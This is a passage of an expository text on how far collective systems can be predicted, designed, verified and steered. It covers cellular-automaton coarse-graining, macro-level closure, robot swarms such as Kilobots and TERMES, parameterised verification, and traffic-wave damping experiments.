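Israeli and Goldenfeld searched through block sizes and projections and found at least one coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched for ways to turn one of the 256 rules into another using blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for those 16 rules, and nobody knows whether larger blocks would work.

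One of the successes is Rule 184, a model of traffic in which a 1 is a car, a 0 is an empty stretch of road, and a car moves right if the space ahead is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of two cells with the number of cars in it. The resulting automaton has three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. It predicts where the jams go without following individual cars.

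### What the coarse description omits

A correct coarse description can be useless. Rule 110, which is universal, is among the 240, and one of its coarse-grainings leads to Rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so if a coarse cell is 1 only when its block of five is 01010, every coarse cell is 0 from the first coarse step onwards. The forecast is always right, but its only content is that 01010 never appears. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this case trivial. As Song and Grochow explain, a rule has a coarse-graining to Rule 0 whenever some block can't appear after the start. The figure of 240 includes such cases, so it overstates how often a coarse view helps.

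Other coarse-grainings of Rule 110 keep much more of its behaviour. A block of six cells has 64 possible states, and two of them can be merged without affecting what the automaton does in the long run. With blocks of 12 cells, 1131 of the 4096 states become unnecessary. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the lost detail *irrelevant* because it makes no lasting difference to the automaton. The coarse automaton can therefore still do everything that Rule 110 does in the long run, so it is just as hard to predict.

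Getting a simpler rule requires discarding *relevant* detail, meaning detail that affects what happens later. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose we group its cells into blocks of three and replace each block with one coarse cell, which is 1 only if all three cells are 1. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, which is easy to predict. Changing one cell in the original row may cause differences that spread without limit, yet the coarse row can stay exactly the same.

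This forecast perfectly predicts long unbroken runs of 1s but tells us very little else about the row. Under Rule 128, a run of 1s loses one cell from each end at every step. In a random row of 3000 cells, a given block of three is all 1s with probability 1/8, and there is only about a 3 per cent chance of finding five such blocks side by side anywhere in the row. So the coarse row will usually be all 0s after two coarse steps, or six steps of the real row, and will stay that way while the real row keeps changing in a random-looking way.

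Israeli and Goldenfeld give a less trivial example of a universal automaton with a predictable coarse version. It has 14 states per cell, and Albert and Culik designed it to imitate all other automata. Each block of two cells maps to one of four coarse states, which never changes. The coarse states show where three kinds of lasting structure are, but not the more complicated activity around them.

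Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) show in *More Really is Different* that even a plain average is not always predictable. Their example is the share of live cells in a universal automaton, averaged over all time. A program inside the automaton can set off unlimited growth if it reaches one answer and not if it reaches another, so anyone who could always work out the average could also work out the program's answer. They extend the result to an idealised magnet, a grid of tiny units that each point up or down, whose lowest-energy arrangement reproduces the automaton's history step by step. They then add large blocks that are all up or all down depending on a single cell of the automaton, so that the average can be worked out from the overall magnetisation.

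Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs an infinite grid, while real magnets are finite. The result is still a reason not to assume that averaging makes a system predictable. Averages are predictable in a large population that mixes freely because no individual's history matters much. In an automaton, however, each cell always has the same neighbours, and a designer can arrange the cells so that one small pattern determines how the whole grid behaves.

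### When a macro-level description is self-contained

Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition applies to deterministic rules. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to systems with randomness, using computer software as the model. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on the states of individual electrons in the machine. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues define three ways in which a macro-level description can be self-contained like this.

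- *Informational closure* means that the past of the macro-level variable predicts its future as well as the complete micro-level past does.
- *Causal closure* is about which differences matter. Put two micro-level pasts in the same group if they give the same forecast for the macro-level variable. Then group the variable's own pasts in the same way. The description is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every difference that matters to the variable's future is visible in the variable itself.
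- *Computational closure* compares models. For any process there is a smallest model that predicts it as well as its past allows, and each state of this model is a group of pasts with the same forecast. The description is computationally closed if one can get the smallest macro-level model by merging states of the smallest micro-level model.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. If the macro-level variable depends only on the system's present state, as a count or an average does, either one also implies computational closure. The converse is false, because computational closure can hold even when some micro-level detail would still improve the forecast.

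Their clearest example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If q is 1 and 30 of the 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls to 29 with probability 30/40 and rises to 31 with probability 10/40. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the count is closed in all three senses.

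This makes precise the claim that people can predict and control a group from macro-level variables alone. Knowing every molecule's position would not improve a forecast of the count. Someone who wants to influence later counts need only set the present one, because choosing particular molecules adds nothing. By contrast, the infected share of a town isn't closed if people meet only the same few others.

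Closure doesn't guarantee that a chosen state will last. In the example, the count on the left drifts towards 20 however many molecules start there. The expected excess over 20 halves about every 14 steps, so anyone who wants 30 molecules to stay on the left has to keep intervening.

A closed variable can still be hard to predict or not worth knowing. The version of Rule 110 with 63 coarse states is closed when viewed every six steps, but it is as hard to predict as Rule 110 itself. Under Rule 150, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. In a ring, each cell counts towards three new values, so whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes. That variable is closed and perfectly predictable, but knowing it reveals almost nothing about the ring.

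It is also hard in practice to tell whether a variable is closed. Rosas and colleagues note that the smallest predictive models of large systems may be too big to estimate from data. Their guarantee about interventions depends on observing the whole system. If the data leave out something important, a variable that looks closed may not respond as expected when someone tries to control it.

### Too many connections

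Small differences can also grow in systems that nobody designed to compute. In 1969 the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced *random Boolean networks* as a model of how genes turn one another on and off. Each network has N switches, which are either on or off. Every switch receives input from K others, chosen at random, and has its own random table that gives its next state for each combination of inputs.

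Each switch feeds into K others on average. If one switch flips, each of those others has an even chance of a different next state, because its table is random. One change therefore leads to about K/2 changes at the next step. By this rough calculation, disturbances die out when K is below 2 and grow when K is above 2. When K is 3, each change leads to an average of 1.5 at the next step, so one flip grows to nearly 60 changes after ten steps in a large network.

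The kind of rule matters as well as the number of connections. Suppose that 90 per cent of the entries in every table are "on". Two entries then differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so one change causes an average of only 0.18K others. With five inputs per switch, that average is 0.9, and disturbances still die out. A designer who can't reduce the connections may therefore be able to choose rules whose outputs change less often.

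A finite deterministic network must eventually repeat itself, but the repeat may take far too long to matter. In a network of 200 switches that each depend on all the others, a typical cycle lasts around 10³⁰ steps. The share of switches that are on can still be easy to predict. In a large network with K = 3 whose tables contain equal numbers of "on" and "off" entries, about half the switches will be on at any time, although the state of a particular switch remains hard to predict.

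### Information that arrives late

Delayed information can spoil even a forecast of the share of programs using each computer. Suppose 100 programs use two equally fast computers, with 70 on A and 30 on B. Every minute, ten programs leave whichever computer looks busier, and none move if the two look equal. With up-to-date information, the number on A goes from 70 to 60 to 50 and stays there. If the information is two minutes old, programs keep leaving A after the loads are equal. The number on A goes 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, and the cycle repeats forever.

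In the late 1980s Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied this problem in what they called *computational ecosystems*, in which many programs choose independently among shared resources. Let f be the share of agents that use one of two resources. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, at an average rate α, and ρ is the probability that it then judges that resource to be the better one. Its information is out of date by a time τ. The share follows the equation

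df/dt = α[ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)]

Whether the share settles depends on the delay and on how sharply agents react. If each extra percentage point of users makes an agent 2 points less likely to choose the resource, the equation implies that the share settles when the delay is less than about 1.2 times the average interval between an agent's decisions, and oscillates otherwise. If an extra point of users reduces the probability by less than 1 point, no delay can cause lasting oscillation. Uncertainty about which resource is better can therefore stabilise the system by making agents react less sharply, though they may settle on a worse division of the work.

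The researchers also studied resources that become more useful as agents join, up to a point, and then become crowded. With these resources, longer delays could turn the regular oscillations into chaos, where a tiny difference at the start eventually makes a detailed forecast useless. The equation has only one macro-level variable, so describing a system with a few aggregate quantities doesn't by itself make its future predictable.

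Mixing different types of agents can restore stability. In the two-computer example, suppose that five of the ten programs that may move each minute see the current loads and the other five see loads from two minutes ago. The number on A then varies only between 45 and 55, because the two groups no longer always move in the same direction. Hogg and Huberman later modelled several types of agents that used late information in different ways, and let the more successful types gain members at the expense of the others. A chaotic system of almost identical agents became varied and settled down, without anyone assigning agents to resources.

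In a later model, Youssefmir and Huberman found that agents that keep switching strategies can cause sudden bursts of activity, even in a system that is stable overall. While the system is calm, the mix of strategies drifts at random and occasionally reaches a combination that can't keep the system stable. The loads on the two resources hardly change during this drift, so someone watching only the loads would have no warning.

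## Can rules be written to produce a chosen result, and checked beforehand?

An engineer usually knows what a group should do and has to find local rules that will produce that behaviour. This is the *inverse problem*, the reverse of predicting what a given rule will do.

In a small case, the same kind of argument solves both. Three agents in a line that started at 0, 0 and 90 settled on 25.7 by averaging with their neighbours. To make them settle on the plain mean, 30, a designer needs a step that preserves the plain total. Averaging fails because it preserves a total that counts the middle agent more heavily. One step that works is for each agent to move its number towards each neighbour's by a third of the difference between them. Each agent then gains exactly what its neighbour loses, so the total stays at 90. The numbers go from 0, 0, 90 to 0, 30, 60, then to 10, 30, 50, and approach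 30.

Most targets have no such direct route. In *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, Li, Ren and Lu (2026) call the inverse problem, finding rules that produce a chosen result, ill-posed. It may have no solution or several, and a small change in the target may require a completely different rule. For example, no rule lets a flock of simple sensors determine whether their number is a perfect square. The engineers behind TERMES, a team of brick-laying robots, write in an account published by O'Reilly that finding rules for a particular outcome is generally even harder than predicting what given rules will do.

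### The cost of trial and error

The obvious method is to try rules until one works. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, reports that people often write programs for robot swarms this way. But the number of possible rules is enormous. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on nine cells, which have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of states, so such a grid has 2⁵¹² possible rules, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Testing each one takes at least one simulation.

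Groups of agents have the same problem. Parunak points out that 100 agents with ten behaviours each require programming only 1000 behaviours, but have about 10¹⁰⁰ joint combinations. Parunak counts this as an advantage because a little programming produces a great variety of group behaviour, but that variety is a concern for anyone who has to test the group.

Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence* asks whether engineering and emergence are compatible. Engineers assemble parts that each have a fixed job. A cell in the Game of Life has no fixed job, since it can belong to a blinking pattern for a long time and then go dead when a glider hits it. Similarly, an ant may be an explorer at one moment and a transporter at the next. The more an agent can act on its own, the less anyone can guarantee what it contributes to the whole.

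Fromm proposes treating each artificial system as a small world with its own laws and studying it through hypotheses and repeated experiments. Once people know which patterns occur there, they can build with them. Cook's computer inside Rule 110, for example, is built from moving patterns that collide in known ways. Fromm adds that engineering such a system makes sense only if we know what kinds of behaviour can appear, even if we can't say when or where. This advice is sound, but searching for a suitable rule still takes a lot of work because each new rule creates a new world to study.

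### Parunak's seven principles

Designers can also narrow the search by copying features that natural groups share. Parunak recommends seven:

1. Make an agent for each thing, such as a machine or a part, rather than for each function, such as scheduling.
2. Keep agents small compared with the system, forgetful, and local in what they sense and do.
3. Avoid any single point of control or failure.
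4. Make agents diverse, but similar enough to work together.
5. Include something that flows and runs down, such as evaporating scent or money that agents spend, so that agents can orient themselves by it.
6. Let agents store and share what they learn.
7. Let agents plan while they act, instead of finishing a plan first.

The second principle matters most for predictability. If each agent is a tiny part of the whole, one agent's failure hardly changes the result. A small program is also easier to understand than a large one.

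Local sensing limits how far a fault can spread. Programmers similarly found that instructions that jump from anywhere in a program to anywhere else made programs easy to break and hard to correct. Seeing further can also make an agent perform worse. Parunak cites predator-prey simulations by Takashina and Watanabe in which agents did better as their sensors' range grew, up to a point, and then worse because the sensors could not convey so much information.

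Forgetting removes outdated information, as evaporation removes the ants' old trails. Parunak helped to build CASCADE, a factory conveyor system in which each segment is an agent that passes surplus parts to its neighbours. The chance of passing a part to a given neighbour rises when that neighbour asks for one and falls when the neighbour receives one. Old requests therefore lose their influence without anyone deleting them.

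These principles come from animal studies and a few industrial systems, and Parunak did not test whether following them makes a group easier to predict. They also do not specify which rule will produce a particular result.

### A thousand robots that form a shape

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal, at Harvard, found rules that make a group of simple robots form a chosen shape, for a large family of flat shapes. The robots, called Kilobots, are about 3 centimetres wide and slide across a table on vibrating motors. Each Kilobot exchanges infrared messages with others up to 10 centimetres away. It uses signal strength to estimate how far away they are, but it cannot tell their direction.

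Every robot receives the same program and a picture of the shape. A person then places four specially programmed "seed" robots beside the packed crowd to mark where the shape should start. The program combines three local behaviours:

- *Gradient formation:* a seed sends out a number that goes up by one each time another robot passes it on, which tells each robot roughly how many steps away the seed is.
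- *Edge-following:* a robot moves around the outside of the group by measuring its distance from the robots at the edge.
- *Localisation:* a robot works out its coordinates from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already have coordinates and don't stand in a straight line.

Robots detect that they are on the outside of the crowd by comparing gradient numbers with their neighbours. A random few set off at a time, to avoid congestion, and follow the edge to the seeds. After entering the shape, a robot stops for good when it is about to leave or is next to a stationary robot with the same gradient number, and the shape fills up in layers.

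The researchers proved that this procedure completes any shape without holes, subject to some restrictions. They then ran it with 1024 robots, which formed two shapes in about 12 hours each, and ran 11 experiments with smaller groups. Every run finished without human help, though some shapes were warped or had small gaps. When about 100 robots made the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time but the robots packed together differently, so one could predict the outline but not where each robot would end up.

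The large group also had problems that would be rare in a small one. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 1000 chance of getting stuck during a run. A group of 30 then has a 3 per cent chance of at least one stuck robot, and a group of 1024 has a 64 per cent chance. One stuck robot can block the edge for all the robots behind it. A Kilobot can't sense directly that it is stuck, but it can detect this from its distances to its neighbours, then restart its motors or signal the others to go around.

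The researchers' models still failed to predict some group behaviour. "A simulation can only go so far," Nagpal says in *Autonomous robots* (2014), a Harvard press release. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots. Passing robots also bumped into the waiting crowd and left sharp corners along its edge, which caused more collisions and made the edge more ragged.

### From a building to traffic rules

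*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes how the TERMES robots build a structure chosen by a user. The robots carry square bricks, climb on what they have built, and sense only what is nearby. They can climb or descend one brick at a time, and they can't push a brick into a gap between two others.

Before work starts, a program called a compiler turns the structure into a map. The map gives the final height of the stack at each site and uses arrows to show the one direction in which robots may travel between each pair of neighbouring sites. The arrows must never form a loop, and every site needs a way in and a way out that a robot can climb. The compiler adds arrows row by row and backtracks whenever an arrow breaks one of these conditions. It either finds a valid map or shows that none exists from the chosen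 starting brick. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of sites, though typical buildings seem to take far less time.

All robots follow the same rule, whatever the building. A robot with a brick climbs on at the start and follows the arrows. It may add the brick to a site if three conditions hold:

- The stack there is below its final height.
- Each neighbour with an arrow pointing to the site is either higher than the site or finished.
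- Each neighbour that the site's own arrows point to is level with it, unless their final heights differ by more than one brick, in which case no robot will ever walk between them.

The robot then moves one site forward and places the brick behind it. One example is a row of three sites, with arrows from the starting brick to A and from A to B, and final heights of 1, 2 and 1.

| Brick added | Height at start | Height of A | Height of B |
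|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On A | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The second brick can't go on A, because B is lower than A at that point. If a robot put it there, the next robot would face a drop of two bricks and could not continue.

Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following this rule will finish the building. They show that the robots never build a cliff across their own route or leave a gap they can't fill. The robots also keep far enough apart that one never changes the stacks another is checking.

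The rule also never blocks every unfinished site. If a neighbour blocks building at a site, that neighbour must be unfinished, and it is either lower than the site or level with it and one arrow back. If the neighbour is blocked too, another unfinished site blocks it in the same way. A chain of blocked sites therefore never goes up, and while it stays level it runs backwards along the arrows. Since the arrows have no loops, the chain can't return to where it began, so it must end at a site where a robot may build.

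The proof guarantees the finished building, but the order in which the robots place the bricks can differ from run to run. The robots need no memory of what they or others have built, because the stacks show it. People can add or remove bricks during the work without affecting the result, as long as the changes fit the rules.

The robots were less reliable in practice than the proof. In a four-hour test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times. It aligned itself correctly on top of a brick in 341 of 342 attempts, but failed to attach a brick properly in 3 of 30. The researchers had to put it back on the ground and reset it six times, for reasons including a dusty sensor and a fall. At that rate, a building of 1000 bricks would need about 200 resets. Werfel and colleagues say that a full-scale system would need more sensors and the ability to cope with broken robots and misaligned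 bricks.

In both projects, the designers wrote one rule that works from a plan, so they did not need a new search for every target. The robots need no leader while they work, but they all carry the same plan, which comes from a central source.

### Letting a computer search

In *automatic design*, a computer searches for the rule. Someone chooses a measure of success, such as the number of objects the robots bring home in ten minutes, and an algorithm looks for the control software with the highest score. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) points out that a measure that rewards only the final result may give too little guidance early in the search. If none of the early candidates brings home an object, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which is closest to working.

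The researchers instead have the system learn from examples. People demonstrate what they want by steering a swarm with a special tool. One part of the learning system then controls the robots, while another learns to distinguish their behaviour from the demonstrations. The first part improves by making them harder to distinguish. The team tested the learned controllers on a swarm of real TurtleBot 4 robots. With this method, people don't have to write a formula for what they want, but it has no proof like the one for TERMES.

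Most such searches use simulation, because thousands of trials on real robots would take too long. The *reality gap* is the difference between how robots behave in simulation and in the world. A search can widen this gap, since the algorithm will also select some rules that score well only because of errors in the simulator. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) recommends running the same software in simulation and on the robot, and limiting the robot to simpler movements at first.

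A swarm simulator must also accurately model the contacts between robots and the ways robots break. The 2018 survey cites Winfield and Nembrini's finding that a robot that fails partially causes more trouble than one that fails completely. A simulation that deletes broken robots would therefore underestimate the trouble they cause.

### Checking every group size

One way to check a rule before building the swarm is *model checking*, in which a computer goes through every state the system can reach. This quickly becomes impractical as robots are added. If one robot can be in 100 states, three robots have a million joint states and ten have 10²⁰. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments with models close to the real control software, in which such checks were feasible only for fewer than four robots.

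Checking a rule for one swarm size may also reveal little about the next. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* gives the example of a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when an eleventh joins. Since robots break down and owners add new ones, a useful guarantee has to cover every swarm size.

Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no method can always check whether a system behaves as intended at every size. Esparza's *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014) sketches a short proof, in which each agent in a line imitates one cell of a Turing machine's tape. An agent stores the symbol in its cell, whether the machine is reading that cell, and if so which instruction comes next. It exchanges messages only with its neighbours. If the machine eventually stops, it has used a finite number of cells, so a long enough line of agents will reach the "stopped" state.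 If the machine never stops, no line will. A method that could check every length could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. As with population protocols, a computer can check any single size, but it can't check them all one by one because there are infinitely many.

The agents in this proof have fixed places in the line. If agents are identical and have no names or places, only the number of agents in each state matters, and the question often becomes decidable. Suppose agents broadcast messages to everyone, and we want to know whether any agent can ever enter an unsafe state. An algorithm can work backwards from that state to all the situations that could lead to it. Adding agents to a dangerous situation never makes it safe, because the original agents can still make the same moves. A finite list of the smallest dangerous situations therefore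 covers infinitely many larger ones, and after enough steps the list stops changing.

A decidable check can still be impractical to run. Esparza reports that the worst-case time to check systems of broadcasting agents grows faster than any function in a class that includes towers of exponentials.

Small changes to the agents can also make the difference between a decidable problem and an undecidable one:

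- If every agent has one clock, an algorithm can tell whether a group of some size can reach a given state. With two clocks each, no algorithm can, according to *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026).
- For robots that move around a ring of any size, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, prove that safety is decidable if all the robots move in step, but undecidable in general if they don't.
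- For agents connected in a tree, safety is undecidable, but *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) shows that it becomes decidable if one considers only runs with a limited number of phases. Such a check can miss a fault that needs more phases to appear.

Designers can use these results when they choose a rule. For instance, making robots move in step may slow them somewhat but make a proof possible.

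### When one size settles the rest

Sometimes the result of checking a small group holds for all larger groups. The size of such a group is called a *cut-off*. With the sensors that count fevers, a flock of four birds will never set off the alert even if every bird has a fever, but any larger flock in which every bird has one will, so the cut-off is five. Someone who guessed four and tested only flocks up to that size would wrongly conclude that the alert can't occur.

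A cut-off does not always exist (*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, 2013). Kouvaros and Lomuscio identified a class of swarms for which a similar threshold can always be found. Their robots move in step on a finite grid and react only to others within a fixed range. For any property that their logical language can express, their procedure finds a swarm size from which the property either always holds or always fails. This need not be the smallest such size, and a computer still has to check a swarm that large.

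Lomuscio and Pirovano extended the approach to swarms that involve chance in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, and tried it on ant-like agents that have to cover an area. A designer can then ask, for example, whether every sufficiently large swarm has at least a 90 per cent chance of finishing within a set time.

Cut-offs also help with the inverse problem of finding rules that produce a chosen result. If a program can construct a rule that is correct for all group sizes up to the cut-off, the rule is correct for every size. But *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that constructing rules even for a small group is typically undecidable, because different agents receive different information.

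### Sampling, and checking in flight

When a proof is not feasible, designers can run many random simulations and count the failures, a method called *statistical model checking*. If 3000 independent runs produce no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 1000. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of robots, although each run takes longer with more of them. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates a robot's control software into a form suitable for such tests. Its checking time grew in proportion to the size of the model, while the checking time of the comparison method grew exponentially. The work concerned individual robots rather than swarms.

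Sampling is poor at ruling out rare failures. Li and colleagues propose at least 10,000 runs where safety is critical. If none of them fails, the chance of failure could still be about 1 in 3300, which is high for a swarm that flies every day. The estimate also applies only to the group sizes and conditions in the simulation, so it does not close the reality gap.

Another option is to check only the next few moments, repeatedly, while the robots are moving. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports a test of this on ordinary commercial drones, over 140 outdoor flights in six swarm deployments. Most earlier methods had run only in simulation or indoors, with cameras to track each robot precisely. The drones predict possible collisions without a central checker, using *reachability analysis*, which works out everywhere a vehicle could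 be within a short time.

The researchers measured how long the calculations and radio messages took, because a late warning is of little use. For a drone flying at 10 metres a second, each extra 0.2 seconds of delay means allowing for another 2 metres of movement. More drones also send more messages. A designer therefore has to balance the size of the swarm against how far ahead the drones check and how often.

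## Can a running group be steered without a central controller?

The designers of TERMES and the Kilobots wrote their robots' rules before the work began, but anyone who wants to influence a flock or a line of traffic has to deal with agents that already follow their own rules. The three main ways to do this are to control a few members, to change the environment they share (as a trading halt does on a stock exchange), and to change a parameter in the rule that every member follows.

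In the town where an infection settles at 50 per cent, making one person out of 10,000 permanently immune lowers the infected share by only 0.01 percentage points. If a tenth of the town becomes immune, the share falls to 40 per cent. If everyone instead meets a tenth fewer people, which changes a parameter, it falls to about 44 per cent, and if everyone meets half as many, the infection dies out. Better ventilation, which changes the environment, would have the same effect as fewer meetings if it prevented the same share of infections.

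One person has little effect in this town because the infected share returns to the same level after a small disturbance. Among agents that average with their neighbours, however, a single agent that never changed its number brought all the others to that number. Any shared number fits the averaging rule equally well, so nothing undoes a small but persistent pull.

### An informed minority

In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated groups in which only a few animals know where to go. Each animal turns away from any neighbour that is too close. If no neighbour is too close, it moves towards those within a wider radius and aligns its direction with theirs. An informed animal follows the same rules but also steers partly in its preferred direction. The other animals have no preferred direction and can't tell which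 animals are informed.

Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed animals to travel with a given accuracy. In a group of 50 with five informed animals, a stronger pull made the group more accurate but also more likely to split. With one informed animal, or with ten or more, the strength of the pull mattered less.

The researchers also tested groups whose informed animals disagreed. In a group of 100, six animals preferred one direction and five preferred another. When the two directions were far apart, the group tended to follow the six, although none of the eleven knew which side was larger. When the directions were close together, the group headed between them.

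These results come from a simulation, though Couzin and colleagues cite evidence that about 5 per cent of the bees in a swarm can guide it to a new nest. The uninformed animals in the model will go anywhere as long as they stay together, but animals with a reason to stay where they are might not follow.

### One added bird

Flocks of birds are a danger at airports, and nobody can command them. Han, Li and Guo (2010), in *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents*, asked whether one artificial bird could lead a flock away. A person controls this bird, which they call a *shill*, but the other birds treat it as one of their own. The method is called *soft control* because the ordinary birds keep following their own rule.

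The birds in the model follow Vicsek's rule without noise. They start with headings between 0° and 180°, and the aim is to turn them all to 180°. At every step, the shill moves to the bird whose heading is furthest from the target and takes a heading a fixed angle closer to 180° than that bird's, or 180° itself if the bird is already within that angle.

The shill can't fly at 180° all the time, because in a group of birds flying at 0° its motion would directly oppose theirs and would not pull them to either side. If it flies at 90° instead, it turns a closely packed group of 50 birds flying at 0° by about 1.1° in one step.

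The proof that this works again relies on a quantity that can't move in the wrong direction. Each bird's new heading lies between the headings around it, so no bird can fall behind the one currently furthest from the target. The shill moves that bird forward by at least some minimum amount, then goes on to the next. After at most as many steps as there are birds, the whole flock has moved closer to 180°, and the process repeats.

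The theorem covers any number of birds in any positions, even if they are too far apart to see one another. The leader in Jadbabaie and colleagues' model had to stay linked to the flock, but this shill can jump anywhere in a single step. It also has to know the position and heading of every bird, and its designer has to know the birds' rule. Nobody commands the birds, but whoever steers them this way needs as much information as a central controller would. Han and colleagues leave open what a shill with limited speed and sight could do.

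An operator who can send signals to the agents does not need a shill. In *Stochastic Broadcast Control of Multi-Agent Swarms* (2016), a random selection of agents receives the same velocity signal, and each adds it to the motion its ordinary rule produces. The operator does not have to choose these leaders, but the agents must be built to accept the signal, so the method cannot steer birds.

### How many members must someone control?

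Bringing every member of a group to any chosen state is harder than turning a flock, which only requires bringing all its members to one shared heading. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many members one must control to do this harder task. In their model, a link from A to B means that A's state affects B's next state in proportion to some weight. A *driver node* is a member that receives its own outside signal. A set of driver nodes makes a network *structurally controllable* if, for almost any weights, suitable signals can take the whole network from any state to any other.

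If A affects B and B affects C, then A is the only driver node needed, because signals sent one after another can reach all three at the right moment. If A affects both B and C directly, what B receives is always a fixed multiple of what C receives, so the two can't be set separately through A and one of them needs its own signal. In general, each member can pass separate control to only one other member. If a hub affects ten others that have no other links, it can pass control to only one of them, so ten of the eleven members must be driver nodes.

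By this count, networks of genes that regulate one another needed about 80 per cent of their members as driver nodes, while some social networks needed very few. The driver nodes tended not to be the hubs.

Cowan and colleagues (2012) objected that the count leaves out each member's own dynamics. Suppose B keeps 50 per cent of its value from one step to the next, C keeps 80 per cent, and both add whatever A sends. If both start at 0 and A sends u₁ and then u₂, the result is

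B = 0.5u₁ + u₂ and C = 0.8u₁ + u₂

To bring B to 1 and leave C at 0, A can send −3.33 and then 2.67. One driver node is now enough because B and C lose their earlier values at different rates. Cowan and colleagues argued that most real networks have dynamics of this kind, so a single signal is enough for structural controllability, although it may have to enter at several nodes. If so, the differences that Liu and colleagues found between kinds of network would largely reflect an assumption of their model.

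An operator with limited energy or imperfect knowledge may fail to control a network even though it is structurally controllable. If C keeps 51 per cent of its value instead of 80, A has to send −100 and then 51 to move B by 1 and leave C at 0. If C actually keeps 52 per cent, but the operator believes it keeps 51, C ends at −1, an error as large as the intended change. But few operators need to set every member's state. A traffic engineer, for example, wants cars to flow smoothly and does not mind which car is where.

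### A jam on an empty ring

Resnick's students got rid of their simulated jams by spacing the cars evenly, but equal spacing is not enough to prevent jams with human drivers. Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, had 22 cars start at equal distances on a single-lane circular track. The track had no junctions, but stop-and-go waves soon formed and moved backwards around it.

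These waves form because small changes in speed grow as they pass from car to car. If each driver slows by 10 per cent more than the driver ahead, a drop of 1 kilometre an hour grows to almost 7 after 20 cars. A driver who absorbs the drop can stop it from growing.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a slightly larger ring, 260 metres round, with 21 or 22 cars. A computer could control the speed of one car while a person steered it. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and close any gaps, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves.

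Once a wave had formed, the controlled car was meant to hold a steady speed close to the traffic's average. The gap in front of it grew when the car ahead sped up and shrank when that car braked, so the controlled car rarely had to brake. In the first run, the researchers tried several speeds in turn.

| Controlled car | Standard deviation of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Flow (cars an hour) |
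|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, with a wave | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1827 |
| Set to 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1780 |
| Set to 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1915 |
| Set to 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2085 |
| Set to 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1952 |
| Set to 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1938 |
| Human driver again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2133 |

At 7.5 metres a second, the car matched the traffic almost exactly. At 8, it kept catching up with the car ahead and slowing down, which brought back the wave. The wave also returned when the human driver took over again. A flock in Han's model would keep its new heading without the shill, but smooth traffic on a crowded ring is unstable, so someone has to keep controlling it.

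In a second run, a trained human driver followed a target speed given by an observer and reduced the standard deviation of speeds by about half. In a third run, a program estimated the average speed from its own car's movements over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and needed no outside information. It reduced the standard deviation by 55 per cent and fuel use by 28 per cent, but the flow of cars fell slightly.

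Stern and colleagues ran each version only once, and they calculated their percentages by comparing the wave with the best period under control, which makes the controller look more effective. The evidence for better flow is the weakest, because in the first run the flow was highest after the controller was switched off.

### One hundred cars on a motorway

In November 2022 a larger team, including some of the same researchers, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 100 controlled cars joined the morning rush hour. Cameras along about four miles of the road tracked every vehicle.

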